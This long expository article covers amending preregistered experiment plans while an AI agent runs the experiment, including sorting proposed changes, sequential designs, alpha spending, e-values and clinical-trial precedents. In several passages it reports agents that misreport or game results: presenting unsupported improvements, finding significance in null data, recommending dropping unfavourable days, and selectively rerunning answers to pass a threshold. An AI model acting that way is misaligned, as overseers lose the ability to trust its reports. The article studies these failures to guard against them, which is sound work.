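# Amending an experiment plan while an AI agent is running it

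## What an experiment plan fixes and why it sometimes has to change

An experiment plan is a written, dated statement of an experiment's question, comparison, outcome, sample size and analysis, which its authors fix before they see any results. Medical researchers have registered such plans publicly for decades. Psychologists adopted the practice later, calling it preregistration, after repeat studies failed to reproduce many published findings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect.

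AI agents now run experiments from such plans. An agent is a program built around a language model, and it writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses its next step. The agent that runs an experiment under a plan is called the executor here. In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose a question, carried out the study and drafted a paper in 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work.

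Most experiment plans change during the experiment because runs crash, a measuring tool turns out to be faulty, or an effect is smaller than expected. Forbidding changes may leave the experiment's question badly answered, but if the executor can change the plan at will, it no longer protects anyone. The practical problem is how to allow changes during the work without defeating the plan's purpose.

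### What a plan contains

Plans for experiments on AI systems specify more details than most. Vaccaro's template covers the exact version of each model, its settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for a positive result. If a second model grades the answers, researchers also commit to the grader's version and instructions, and to a rule for handling refusals. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. The approved specifications in *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design that researchers and agents ran together, also set the criteria for an answer and a budget of computing hours.

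*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) adds a list of every run the experiment should produce. If the plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, someone has to account for the other four, and a reader who sees only the 20 results may not notice that any are missing.

The plan's first use is to give someone who did not watch the work a short document to check it against. Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight study packages and showed them to 18 AI judges without the approved plan. Between 16 and 18 judges flagged each of the six faults that left a contradiction in the package. When something was simply missing, only one or two judges flagged it. The test was small and home-made, and the judges were told to abstain when in doubt, so it is weak evidence of how good such judges are. But even without these results, whether a missing file matters depends on whether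 the plan required it, and nobody can work that out from the package.

In one of Fujimura's runs, an agent was studying whether satellite data help to match similar wetlands. Before seeing results, it wrote down a rule for when an improvement would count. Control runs with scrambled satellite data then changed the outcome as much as the real data did, but the agent still presented the improvement in its draft's abstract without applying the rule. A second AI model with access to the records caught this when reviewing the draft, and the agent restated its main result as not established.

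Reading the report carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against the plan. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas drew opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI review of methods passed 86% of their reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

### A test with a known error rate

The plan's other use is statistical. Even if a new training method changes nothing, two batches of answers will differ a little by luck, so the analyst needs a rule for how large a difference counts. A statistical test provides that rule. An analyst who tests at the 5% level sets the threshold so that, when there is no effect, luck alone crosses it in one experiment out of twenty. This 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none is the false-positive rate. It describes the whole procedure rather than any single result, so nobody can work it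 out without knowing what the analyst would have done if the data had been different.

An analyst who runs twenty independent tests of a useless method at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect (1 − 0.95²⁰). Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) note in *The Preregistration Revolution* that a result past the 5% line means something very different when it comes from the only test than when it comes from one of 20, 200 or 2,000. Correcting for a known number of tests is fairly easy, but it is harder to correct for an analyst who reports a single test after using the data to choose it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) imagine an agent that studies a rise in the minimum wage and can report on teenagers or on adults. Either test would be sound if the agent had chosen it beforehand. If the agent looks at the data first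 and reports on the group with the larger effect, the test no longer limits false positives to 5%, even though the agent ran it correctly, described it accurately and had no wish to mislead.

This is why researchers distinguish confirmatory results from exploratory ones. A confirmatory result comes from a test that was fixed before anyone saw its data, or changed only in ways that keep the false-positive rate known. An exploratory result comes from an analysis chosen after looking at the data. Exploring is useful because it can reveal things researchers had not thought to look for. But the data that suggested an idea cannot also test it, so an exploratory result needs fresh data before anyone should treat it as confirmed.

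### Why plans change

Nosek and colleagues describe a psychologist who plans to observe 100 infants. Only 60 parents come, and some of the babies fall asleep, which the plan did not cover. She can write a new rule for sleeping babies, and the test is still meaningful if she does so before seeing the outcomes. If she does so afterwards, reporting the change openly still helps the reader, but the risk of bias is higher.

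Plans for recent AI experiments have also had to change. The plan behind *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how language models hand work to each other, reached version 1.8. One revision narrowed the main analysis to a single model because of scheduling, and a later one replaced a model that the researchers had meant to bring back. They froze each revision before the runs or analysis it governed. A change written down before the step it governs is an amendment, while a departure that nobody wrote down beforehand is a deviation, whether or not anyone noticed it. Psychologists tend to use "deviation" for both.

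Sticking rigidly to a plan carries its own risks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, preregistration was never meant to be irreversible, and the editor of the journal *Psychological Science* holds that departing from a plan can be much better than sticking to it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* goes further, arguing that strict adherence can commit researchers to a faulty analysis and that preregistration alone guarantees nothing about error rates. The statistical point is right, since a plan can specify a bad test as firmly as a good one. But a plan is still useful, because without one a reader cannot tell a correction from a convenient choice.

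Even then, the reader depends on someone disclosing the change. According to the same association's article, a Belgian team compared 23 papers with their registered plans and found that nearly all had departed from them, with only one case fully disclosed.

### When an AI agent does the work

All of this was already true of human researchers, but an agent makes it much faster to try another analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff read the results of product experiments. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. Such searches used to be limited by analysts' time, but the agent answers in seconds, and each extra analysis is another chance of a false positive.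 An agent can also search without a user choosing each step. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents asked for a compelling finding reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time on data with no effects.

The same question can be tested in many ways. Vaccaro used 2,430 versions of one experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just heard. The versions differed in such things as model, prompt and treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

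Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering a study that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit the search and that a plan now has to do so. This seems right for any result that people will act on. But the economists have a point, because fresh data is also cheap and a doubtful result can soon be tested again.

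A second difference is that the agent both does the work and reports it, often to people who never open the code. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions had passed an AI judge's integrity check. When the researchers traced a sample of the reported numbers by hand, about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Someone who only searches the agent's files for a reported number will therefore usually find it, even if it doesn't support the claim.

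An agent can also work so fast that waiting for an answer means missing many experiments. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. If the agent had stopped to ask a question in the evening and received the answer twelve hours later, it would have run about 175 fewer. Karpathy's agent had little reason to ask, because it was tuning a small model against a fixed score and had no hypothesis to protect, but an executor with a plan does have reason to ask.

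### A running example

Take an invented experiment. A laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model deceive less often than the current method does. The executor puts 400 independent scenarios to a model trained each way, and a grader, itself a language model, marks each answer as deceptive or not. Each of the two groups is an arm. The researchers expect deceptive answers in 30% of scenarios under the current method and 20% under the new one. The plan provides for one test, at the end, at the 5% level. It is two-sided, meaning that a difference in either direction counts. The test uses the statistic

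$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of deceptive answers in the two arms, $p$ is the share in both arms together, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of scenarios. The bottom of the fraction is the size of difference that luck typically produces. If z lies beyond 1.96 in either direction, the researchers report an effect. With 400 scenarios per arm and a true drop from 30% to 20%, the test will detect the effect about 90% of the time, a figure that statisticians call its power.

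The plan does not include an interim look, which is an examination of results by arm before the planned end. But the executor can see the grades because it collects them. After 200 scenarios per arm, it counts 60 deceptive answers under the current method and 50 under the new one, which gives z = 1.12. Three things might then happen.

In event A, 12 runs crash and leave no answer to grade. The plan contains no rule on whether to repeat them or leave them out.

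In event B, the executor, having seen the counts, inspects the grader and finds that it marks refusals as deceptive. A model that declines to answer has not deceived anyone, so the grader is measuring the wrong thing. The executor takes the refusals out of the deceptive counts and leaves the scenarios in the totals:

| At 200 scenarios per arm | Current method | New method | z |
|---|---|---|---|
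| Refusals marked as deceptive | 60 (30%) | 50 (25%) | 1.12 |
| Refusals not marked as deceptive | 56 (28%) | 36 (18%) | 2.38 |

The repair is made in good faith, but it also favours the new method by moving z past 1.96, the threshold the plan set for the final test. Perhaps nobody would have inspected the grader if the first counts had looked better. But if the executor leaves the grader alone, it will finish the experiment with a measure it knows to be wrong. The laboratory would have avoided this dilemma if the plan had included the kind of rule for refusals that Vaccaro's template requires.

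In event C the grader is sound, but the difference is five percentage points instead of the ten the researchers expected. If the true difference is five points, the planned test has only about a 35% chance of detecting it, and the obvious remedy is to add scenarios. Adding them because of the counts is a data-informed change, meaning one that a person or agent chose after seeing results the change could affect. The repair in event B is also data-informed, but the executor could settle event A without looking at the counts.

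### Four methods and three kinds of oversight

There are four main ways to handle such events. The researchers can write adaptation rules into the original plan, as in adaptive clinical trials, specifying what will change, and how, if the data meet a given condition. The executor can log each amendment and the reason for it before running the affected step. The plan can include checkpoints where the executor must stop until a person decides. Or the executor can make the change and label the affected results as exploratory, to be tested again on new data or on a holdout (data that nobody looks at until the analysis is final).

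How much oversight each method preserves depends on whether oversight means that a person decides before the change takes effect, that a person can trace the change afterwards, or that the false-positive rate stays known. A method can provide one of these without the others. A person might approve the repair in event B after reading both rows of the table, and the executor might log it, but the false-positive rate would still be unknown because nobody can say how often a disappointing count would have led someone to inspect the grader. With a well-built adaptation rule that a person approved in advance, the executor can enlarge the sample with nobody present and keep the false-positive rate intact.

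## Sorting a proposed change before acting on it

A crashed run and a faulty grader need different treatment. An agent that treats every change alike will either interrupt people over minor changes or redesign the experiment on its own. It can avoid both by sorting each proposed change before acting on it, according to what the change affects, what its proposer had already seen, and whether the plan has a rule for it.

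The answers determine which of five responses applies. The executor may repair a fault and record the repair, apply a rule already in the plan, or write an amendment and continue without waiting for approval. For more serious changes, it must either stop until a person approves or leave the experiment as it is and start a new study with a new plan.

### What the change touches

Medical regulators already sort changes to clinical trials. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), researchers need an ethics committee's approval before they change a trial's plan. They can make a change without waiting for approval if it removes an immediate hazard to participants or, where local rules allow, if it is purely logistical or administrative. Committees can review minor changes through a quicker process.

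The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) defines a substantial modification to a clinical trial as one likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. *How to Classify Changes to Ongoing Clinical Trials* classifies adding a trial site as substantial, but not updating a sponsor's contact details. An official British list of substantial changes, *Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* (2026), includes a new primary objective, new measurements for the main outcome and design changes with a significant statistical impact. Substantial changes need approval but are still common. Slides from PHUSE, an industry association for clinical data, report 14,210 of them in 5,278 European trials since January 2022, or nearly three per trial.

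An experiment on language models may have no participants to protect, but the part of the European definition about data fits it well. The least serious changes affect only infrastructure, such as the machines that run the models. Changes to settings that should stay constant, such as the maximum answer length, are more serious, and changes to the sample size are more serious still. A change to the outcome, the grader or the statistical test ranks above all of these because it alters what counts as a positive result. A change to the comparison alters which arms the experiment has, and a change to the question makes it a different experiment.

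### What the proposer had seen

The European definition does not depend on what the proposer knew. Trials deal with that separately, by blinding staff (keeping them unaware of who received which treatment) and sometimes by having an independent committee review the interim results. An executor that collects the grades has neither safeguard, so whoever sorts a proposed change has to consider what the executor has seen.

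Willroth and Atherton (2024), psychologists who designed a standard form for reporting departures from a plan, distinguish five stages at which a departure can occur, from before any data exist to after the planned analysis has produced its result. An AI agent running the experiment can pass through the later stages in seconds, so it is more useful to ask whether whoever proposed the change had seen no data, only data pooled across arms, or results for each arm.

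Pooled data combine the results of all arms. In the running example, someone who saw only pooled data after 200 scenarios per arm would know that 110 of 400 answers (27.5%) were deceptive, but not which method was ahead. Pooled data should count as results by arm if one arm's rate is already known, because the other arm's rate can then be inferred. For example, anyone who knows from earlier work that the current method deceives in about 30% of scenarios can infer that the new one deceives in about 25%.

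Laboratories can put the proposal to a fresh copy of the agent that has no access to the grades, an option they rarely have with people. But the request must not reveal the results. If the executor asks whether to inspect the grader "because the effect is smaller than expected", the fresh copy is no longer blind to them.

### Whether the plan has a rule

If the plan has a rule that fits the case, the executor should apply it even if someone has already seen results, because the researchers chose the response before any results could influence them. The executor must be able to apply the rule without further judgement. "Repeat any run that returns no answer, up to three times" meets this condition, but "replace the grader if it seems unreliable" leaves the executor to decide what seems unreliable, so the plan effectively has no rule for that case.

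The table gives the treatment for each combination.

| What the change touches | Plan has a rule that fits | No rule; proposer saw nothing or only pooled data | No rule; proposer saw results by arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Apply the rule | Repair and record | Repair and record if the repair leaves no choice; otherwise stop for approval |
| A setting meant to stay constant | Apply the rule | Amend and continue | Stop for approval |
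| Sample size | Apply the rule | Amend and continue | Stop for approval |
| Outcome, grader or test | Apply the rule | Stop for approval | Stop for approval |
| Comparison | Apply the rule | Stop for approval | Start a new study |
| Question | Start a new study | Start a new study | Start a new study |

A change that affects two things belongs in the lower of their two rows. A change to the outcome requires approval even when nobody has seen any results. Changing it then would not affect the false-positive rate, but the executor would be measuring something other than what people approved.

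The table shows who decides, but that person still needs criteria for deciding. Willroth and Atherton suggest that a departure is probably justifiable if the work cannot go on without it or if it clearly improves the research. Otherwise, they suggest keeping to the plan and reporting the alternative analysis beside it. They say that changing the significance threshold or switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test is likely to be hard to justify.

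### Causes of change in AI experiments

The reason for a change also matters. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five reasons: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that a supporting hypothesis is false. Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the test's severity, which is roughly how likely the test is to expose a false claim. A deviation can reduce or increase severity, and it can also make the conclusion more valid. So a good reason is not enough to decide how to handle a change, and changes made for the same reason can fall in different rows of the table.

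If a provider withdraws a model version halfway through a study, the type of change depends on the model's role. If the model was one of the arms, losing it changes the comparison. If it was the grader, losing it changes the outcome measure, although the executor can limit the damage by having the replacement regrade every stored answer. If it only converted file formats, replacing it is an infrastructure repair.

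Providers may also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as Vaccaro warns. This is worse than a withdrawal because no error message appears. If the executor alternates between arms, an update affects both about equally. If it finishes one arm before starting the other, the arms differ by the update as well as the training method, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

The computing budget might also run out, say after only 300 scenarios per arm. If nobody chose the stopping point by looking at the counts, the test would keep its 5% false-positive rate, but its chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% would fall from about 90% to about 81%. The executor might instead save money by allowing each model fewer words or attempts, but this is riskier because, as Vaccaro notes, such limits can change an agent's average performance and even its strategies.

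Contamination can also prompt a proposed change. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is contaminated if a model saw the questions during training and may be recalling the answers. If the laboratory finds the overlap by searching the training data, it can list the affected scenarios without looking at any grades. But if it starts searching because one arm did suspiciously well, the change is data-informed, and the laboratory may never search the other arm as thoroughly.

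### Sorting events A, B and C

Event A, the 12 crashed runs, concerns infrastructure. The plan has no rule for it, so Willroth and Atherton would call the decision an unregistered step. The executor has seen the counts, so it may proceed alone only if the repair requires no choices from it. Repeating all 12 runs with the same scenarios and settings meets that condition, because it restores the sample that the plan called for. Leaving them out would change the sample size. The treatment is therefore to repair and record, provided that the crashes really are an infrastructure problem. If long answers caused them, raising the length limit would change a setting, and the executor would have to stop for approval. It should also check whether nearly all 12 crashes came from one arm, which would suggest that the models contributed to the crashes.

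In event B, the executor must stop for approval because the change affects the grader, the executor has seen results by arm, and there is no rule for refusals. In Lakens's terms, the supporting hypothesis that the grader measures only deception has turned out to be false. Correcting the grader makes the conclusion more valid, but choosing the correction after seeing the counts makes the test less severe. The person who decides has to weigh both effects.

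Event C also needs approval, because the executor wants a larger sample after seeing results by arm. The change is hard to fit under any of Lakens's five reasons unless the expected ten-point difference counts as an error in the plan. Nothing is broken, and the experiment can still finish as designed. Adding scenarios and running the original test would not keep the false-positive rate under control, but there are statistical methods for enlarging a sample at this stage that do.

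### Repairs that hide a choice

Repairs, in the top row of the table, are the easiest category to abuse because the executor can make them without asking anyone and the word "repair" sounds harmless. Vaccaro warns of researchers who rerun or filter a model's outputs until they match expectations. This is easy with language models because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

Suppose the original grader is sound, and the executor has counted 50 deceptive answers from the new method against 60 from the other. It reads through the 50, decides that 12 look wrong, perhaps because the model seems to have misread the scenario, and reruns them. If each has a one-in-four chance of being deceptive the second time, about nine will no longer be deceptive. The new method's count then falls to 41, and z rises from 1.12 to 2.19, past the 1.96 threshold, although neither model has changed.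 Real scenarios differ, and some would draw a deceptive answer nearly every time, so the shift might be smaller. But it would still favour the new method, because only its deceptive answers were rerun.

This event has the same number of reruns as event A, and a brief record of either might read "12 failed runs repeated". They differ in how the executor picked the runs. In event A it could identify them by the absence of an answer, without reading anything, while here it had to read the answers and judge them. A genuine repair covers every run that meets a criterion someone could apply without knowing the answer's content or its arm. The executor should also keep the original outputs so that a reviewer can check what it replaced.

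### Changes that nobody proposes

This sorting misses silent deviations, because it depends on someone noticing a change and proposing it. One example comes from the AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents a computer each and a shared goal. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes how the agents planned to test whether an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. Their design had 18 conditions and called for 126 participants, or seven per condition.

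The agents collected 39 responses. On the last day, one agent exported the data and found no record of which condition each participant had been in. The survey had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign people to conditions, but none of them had built the assignment step. This made the planned comparison impossible, and it would have been impossible even with the full 126 responses.

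A language model wrote AI Digest's narrative, which carries a warning about possible errors. But *Research Robots*, Tekofsky's staff account of the same project, also reports 39 participants and a missing experimental condition. Tekofsky traces the loss to when the agents scaled down an overambitious design and, in the process, merged the recruitment form with the experiment. They had openly decided to run a simpler study, but none of them had proposed a study without conditions. In a pilot, three of the agents filled in the survey. The agent that analysed the responses complained that the sample was too young, but none of the agents noticed that the conditions were missing.

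These were 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and one failed project cannot show how often this happens. People make the same kind of mistake, and many of their departures from a plan never feel like decisions to them. The Belgian team that compared published papers with their plans also asked authors about undisclosed departures. Willroth and Atherton report that the authors mentioned reviewers' suggestions, honest mistakes and details they had thought too minor to report.

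Silent deviations are also harder to handle once found. By then the finder has often seen the results and may have searched because of them. In event B, for example, a more welcome count might not have led anyone to search, so the deviations people find are a biased sample of those that occurred.

The remedy is to compare the work with the plan on a schedule that does not depend on the results, starting with the first few runs. In the running example, the executor could confirm that the two arms call two different models, that each has received the planned prompts, and that both have completed the same number of scenarios. None of these checks requires a grade, so they do not add false positives. In the AI Village, counting the pilot responses in each condition would have revealed the fault before recruitment began.

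If a check finds a mismatch, the executor can propose a correction for the remaining runs and sort it like any other proposed change. Completed runs remain deviations. The European Medicines Agency guideline requires investigators to document every deviation and sponsors to set criteria for which ones are important, meaning those that may significantly affect the data's reliability or participants' rights and safety. An AI laboratory would do well to write its own criteria into the plan, because someone who has already seen the results can easily call an awkward deviation unimportant.

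## Writing the rules for change into the plan

Drug trials offer the most developed way of planning for change. In an adaptive trial, researchers examine the results partway through and may then stop early, enlarge the sample or drop a treatment, following rules they wrote before the first patient enrolled. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline on such trials. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" after an interim analysis of the trial's own data. This definition excludes unplanned changes, even if an independent committee proposes them. It would cover a larger sample in event C if the laboratory had written a rule for it, but not the improvised repair of the grader in event B.

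### Looking more than once

An analyst who tests at the 5% level halfway through an experiment and again at the end has two chances of getting a false positive. If the two tests used separate data, the chance of at least one false positive would be 9.75%. Because the final test includes the data from the first half, the two results tend to agree, and the actual chance is about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14%.

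Group sequential designs bring the rate back to 5% by raising the thresholds. Pocock, a British statistician, proposed using the same threshold at every look. With two looks, z must pass 2.18 at either one. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts high and falls, so that with two looks z must pass 2.80 halfway through or 1.98 at the end. For the running example, with a look at 200 scenarios per arm, the designs compare as follows:

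| Design | Threshold at 200 per arm | Threshold at 400 per arm | Chance of stopping at 200 if the true drop is from 30% to 20% | Overall chance of detecting that drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | none | 1.96 | none | about 90% |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | about 55% | about 88% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | about 31% | about 90% |

Pocock's design stops sooner when the effect is real, but a final z of 2.1, which would have been significant under the original plan, no longer is. The O'Brien–Fleming design keeps the final significance threshold almost the same as in the original plan, so it is easier to recommend to a laboratory that mainly wants a reliable answer.

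In event C, z is 1.12, so neither design would stop for success and the executor would carry on to 400. The plan could also include a futility rule, which ends an experiment that is unlikely to succeed. Whether event C would trigger one depends on the difference assumed for the remaining scenarios. If the true difference is the five points seen so far, z has about a 29% chance of passing 1.98 at the end. If it is the ten points the researchers expected, the chance is about 74%. A futility rule therefore needs both an assumed difference and a cut-off.

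Even with these thresholds, an experiment that stops early for success tends to overstate the effect. To pass 2.80 at 200 scenarios per arm, the observed drop must be at least about 12 percentage points. If the true drop is 10, every experiment that stops halfway for success will overstate it. ICH asks researchers to plan an estimate that corrects for this bias, and to report both the interim result and the result from all the data, since more data usually arrive during the interim analysis. The same would happen to an executor running many scenarios in parallel.

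### Spending the false-positive rate

Those thresholds assume that the look happens exactly halfway, but an executor that works in batches might reach 240 scenarios per arm before the look. Lan and DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with alpha spending, in which the plan specifies how much of the permitted false-positive rate (alpha) the analyst may have used by each point in the experiment.

The simplest schedule spends alpha in proportion to the data collected. At 200 of 400 scenarios per arm, the analyst may have spent half of the 5%, which gives a threshold of 2.24. At 240 scenarios, the analyst may have spent 3%, which gives a threshold of 2.17. The analyst then calculates the final threshold from the remaining alpha, allowing for the overlap between the two sets of data. Other schedules give thresholds close to Pocock's or to O'Brien and Fleming's.

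Alpha spending lets the analyst move or add a look, but the reason must not come from the results by arm. Taking a look at 240 because a batch ran long is harmless. If the executor brings a look forward because the new method has just done well, the calculation no longer holds.

### Changing the sample size

Researchers choose a sample size by guessing how variable the outcome will be and how large the effect is. They can correct the guess about variability without knowing which arm is ahead. In the running example, variability depends on the overall share of deceptive answers. The researchers expected 25% across both arms, and the pooled figure after 200 scenarios per arm is 27.5%. If they still want to detect a drop of ten points, they need about 25 more scenarios per arm than planned. ICH prefers that such corrections use only pooled data, and wants the rule in the plan so that readers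 can be confident nobody looked at the results by arm.

Adding twenty-five scenarios would help little with event C, where the doubtful guess is the size of the effect. Correcting it requires the results by arm and more care with the test. ICH warns that enlarging a sample in response to the estimated effect, then analysing the data in the usual way, can more than double the false-positive rate.

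A laboratory that had foreseen a smaller effect might have written this rule into its plan. After 200 scenarios per arm, the agent calculates the absolute value of z. If it is 2.80 or more, the agent stops and reports an effect. If it is at least 0.5 but less than 2.0, the agent continues to 1,200 scenarios per arm. Otherwise, the agent finishes at 400 per arm. At the end, it tests all the data against a threshold of 1.98.

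The rule fixes the response to every possible interim result, so the false-positive rate can be calculated in advance. It is almost exactly 5%. When there is no effect, extending after a poor first half raises the rate because a difference has more chance to appear by luck, while extending after a fairly good first half lowers it because the extra data dilutes a lucky start. Over the range from 0.5 to 2.0, the increase and decrease roughly cancel out.

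In event C, z is 1.12, so the rule extends the experiment to 1,200 scenarios per arm. If the true difference is five points, the extension raises the chance of detecting it, given the data so far, from about 29% to about 80%. The executor has no decision to make, and no one has to be awake to approve the change.

A bigger sample also lets a smaller difference count as a positive result. With 400 scenarios per arm, a difference of about 6.2 percentage points would pass the threshold, while with 1,200 about 3.6 points would be enough. ICH therefore asks researchers to decide beforehand how small an effect would still be worth having. If a four-point drop in deception would not persuade the laboratory to adopt the new method, it should set a lower maximum sample size.

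### Dropping arms

The running example has only two arms. If the laboratory were comparing three new training methods with the current one, it could drop the weakest halfway through to save computing. The plan would have to split the 5% among the three comparisons. The simplest way is to test each method at a third of 5%, a threshold of 2.39, and keep that threshold for the methods that remain. Dropping an arm then cannot raise the false-positive rate, provided the others keep their planned sample sizes.

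The threshold should stay the same when only one new method is left, even though only one test remains. That method survived partly because it did well in the first half, and some of its lead is probably luck. ICH notes that, for the same reason, picking the treatment with the largest interim effect overestimates that effect on average. Choosing very early makes the overestimate worse and may eliminate the better treatment.

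### Tests that allow a look at any time

All these designs limit when or how often the analyst may look. An e-value removes that limit. It measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler gains nothing on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

Suppose the laboratory pairs each answer from the current method with one from the new method. If both answers in a pair are deceptive, or neither is, the stake stays the same. If only one is deceptive, a bet sized for a drop in deceptive answers from 30% to 20% multiplies the stake by 1.26 when the current method produced the deceptive answer, and by 0.74 when the new one did. If the training makes no difference, these two outcomes are equally likely, and the bet is fair because the multipliers average 1.

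The stake starts at 1. Write $M_t$ for its value after $t$ pairs. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in the 1930s, states that if there is no effect,

$$P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

For a false-positive rate of 5%, 1/α is 20. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst looks or when they stop, so an executor could check after every pair.

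This freedom reduces the power of the test. To match the two-sided test in the plan, the laboratory would put half its stake on each direction. If the true drop is from 30% to 20%, the total reaches 20 within 400 pairs about 80% of the time, while the single planned test would detect that drop about 90% of the time.

The size of the bet must also suit the size of the effect. In event C, the 60 and 50 deceptive answers might consist of 15 pairs in which both models deceived, 45 in which only the current one did, and 35 in which only the new one did. The total stake would then be about 0.42. Adding scenarios would be legitimate but might achieve little, because a bet sized for a ten-point difference typically doesn't increase the total stake when the true difference is five. Even a bet sized for five points would typically need nearly 1,200 pairs to bring the total stake to 20.

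The laboratory can reduce this problem by spreading the stake over several effect sizes, or by using earlier pairs to set the size of the next bet. Either is valid if the plan specifies the betting method. Running several kinds of bet and reporting only the one with the largest e-value is not valid, because that is still a search for a favourable analysis. An e-value remains valid no matter when the laboratory looks at the results, but only if the measurements are sound, so it does not protect against a change of grader.

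### What drug regulators ask for

The ICH draft adds four requirements to those for an ordinary trial plan. Researchers must justify adapting the trial at all by comparing their design with alternatives, including a fixed one. They must control the false-positive rate, usually with special methods. They must estimate the effect reliably, with little or no bias. They must also restrict access to the interim results.

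The last of these takes up much of the draft because leaked interim results can affect a trial in ways that ICH describes as difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for. For example, an investigator who hears that a treatment is doing poorly may recruit different patients or lose interest in keeping them in the trial. ICH recommends that only an independent committee, outside the company and with no other role in the trial, see results by arm. Relabelling the treatments A and B does not make those results safe for others to see.

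ICH also distinguishes between rules that researchers must follow exactly and rules they may override, and it recommends the second kind for futility. If researchers ignore a futility rule of this kind and continue, the false-positive rate does not rise, because they set the threshold for success as if the rule did not exist. Some methods for changing the sample, including combination tests, allow similar freedom. In the running example, however, the 5% rate holds only if researchers exactly follow the rule for extending to 1,200. ICH wants plans that use such methods to document how much depends on following the rules.

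The E20 draft dates from June 2025 and still seems to be a draft in December 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator's account of the June 2026 assembly, lists a different guideline as adopted. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page reports that the November assembly adopted a guideline on drug stability "among other things", and does not mention E20. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had its own final guidance since 2019. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, that guidance accepts that a monitoring committee's recommendation may depart from the planned algorithm.

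Drug companies broadly welcome E20. In comments collected by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an association of research contractors writes that the lack of an international guideline has held adaptive trials back. But *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies also object that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying a fixed one.

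They have a point, because a fixed design with a badly guessed sample size can waste an entire trial, yet nobody asks the researchers to justify not adapting. ICH argues that an adaptive design adds risks of its own, above all that interim results will influence the people running the trial. That is a good reason for extra scrutiny in a hospital, where hundreds of staff may notice a change, but a weaker one for an experiment on language models, where a program can apply the rule without showing anyone the interim results. An AI laboratory could reasonably ask researchers to justify either kind of design in the same way, by simulating how it would perform if their guesses were wrong.

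### A pandemic plan written before the pandemic

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia that began enrolling patients in 2016, shows how much adaptation can be planned in advance. Its designers remembered the 2009 influenza pandemic, when most trials started too late to help, so they wrote an appendix on what would change if a new pandemic arrived. Patients with the new infection would form a separate group, with more frequent interim analyses and an outcome that doctors could measure sooner.

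When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the investigators activated those provisions. They still had to add the new treatments by amendment, since nobody in 2016 could have known which drugs to try. But the method for comparing them already existed, including the rule for declaring a treatment superior. REMAP-CAP uses Bayesian statistics, in which analysts update the probability that a treatment works as data arrive. A treatment counted as superior once that probability passed 99%.

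One comparison tested tocilizumab and sarilumab, two arthritis drugs that dampen the immune response. At a scheduled interim analysis in late 2020, the probability that tocilizumab was better than giving no such drug reached 99.75%. As the plan specified, the investigators stopped assigning patients to the control arm in November and kept comparing the active drugs with one another. In the results they published the following February, 28% of the 350 patients given tocilizumab had died in hospital, compared with 22% of the 45 given sarilumab and 36% of the 397 in the control arm.

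No rule in the plan, by contrast, called for stopping the steroid comparison. In June 2020 RECOVERY, a separate British trial, announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. REMAP-CAP's investigators could no longer justify withholding steroids, so they stopped the comparison after 403 patients. Their own data had not settled the question, since the probabilities that the trial's two ways of giving hydrocortisone were superior were 93% and 80%, both below the 99% threshold. ICH's definition of an adaptive design also excludes changes prompted by information from outside the trial.

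### Keeping the results from the executor

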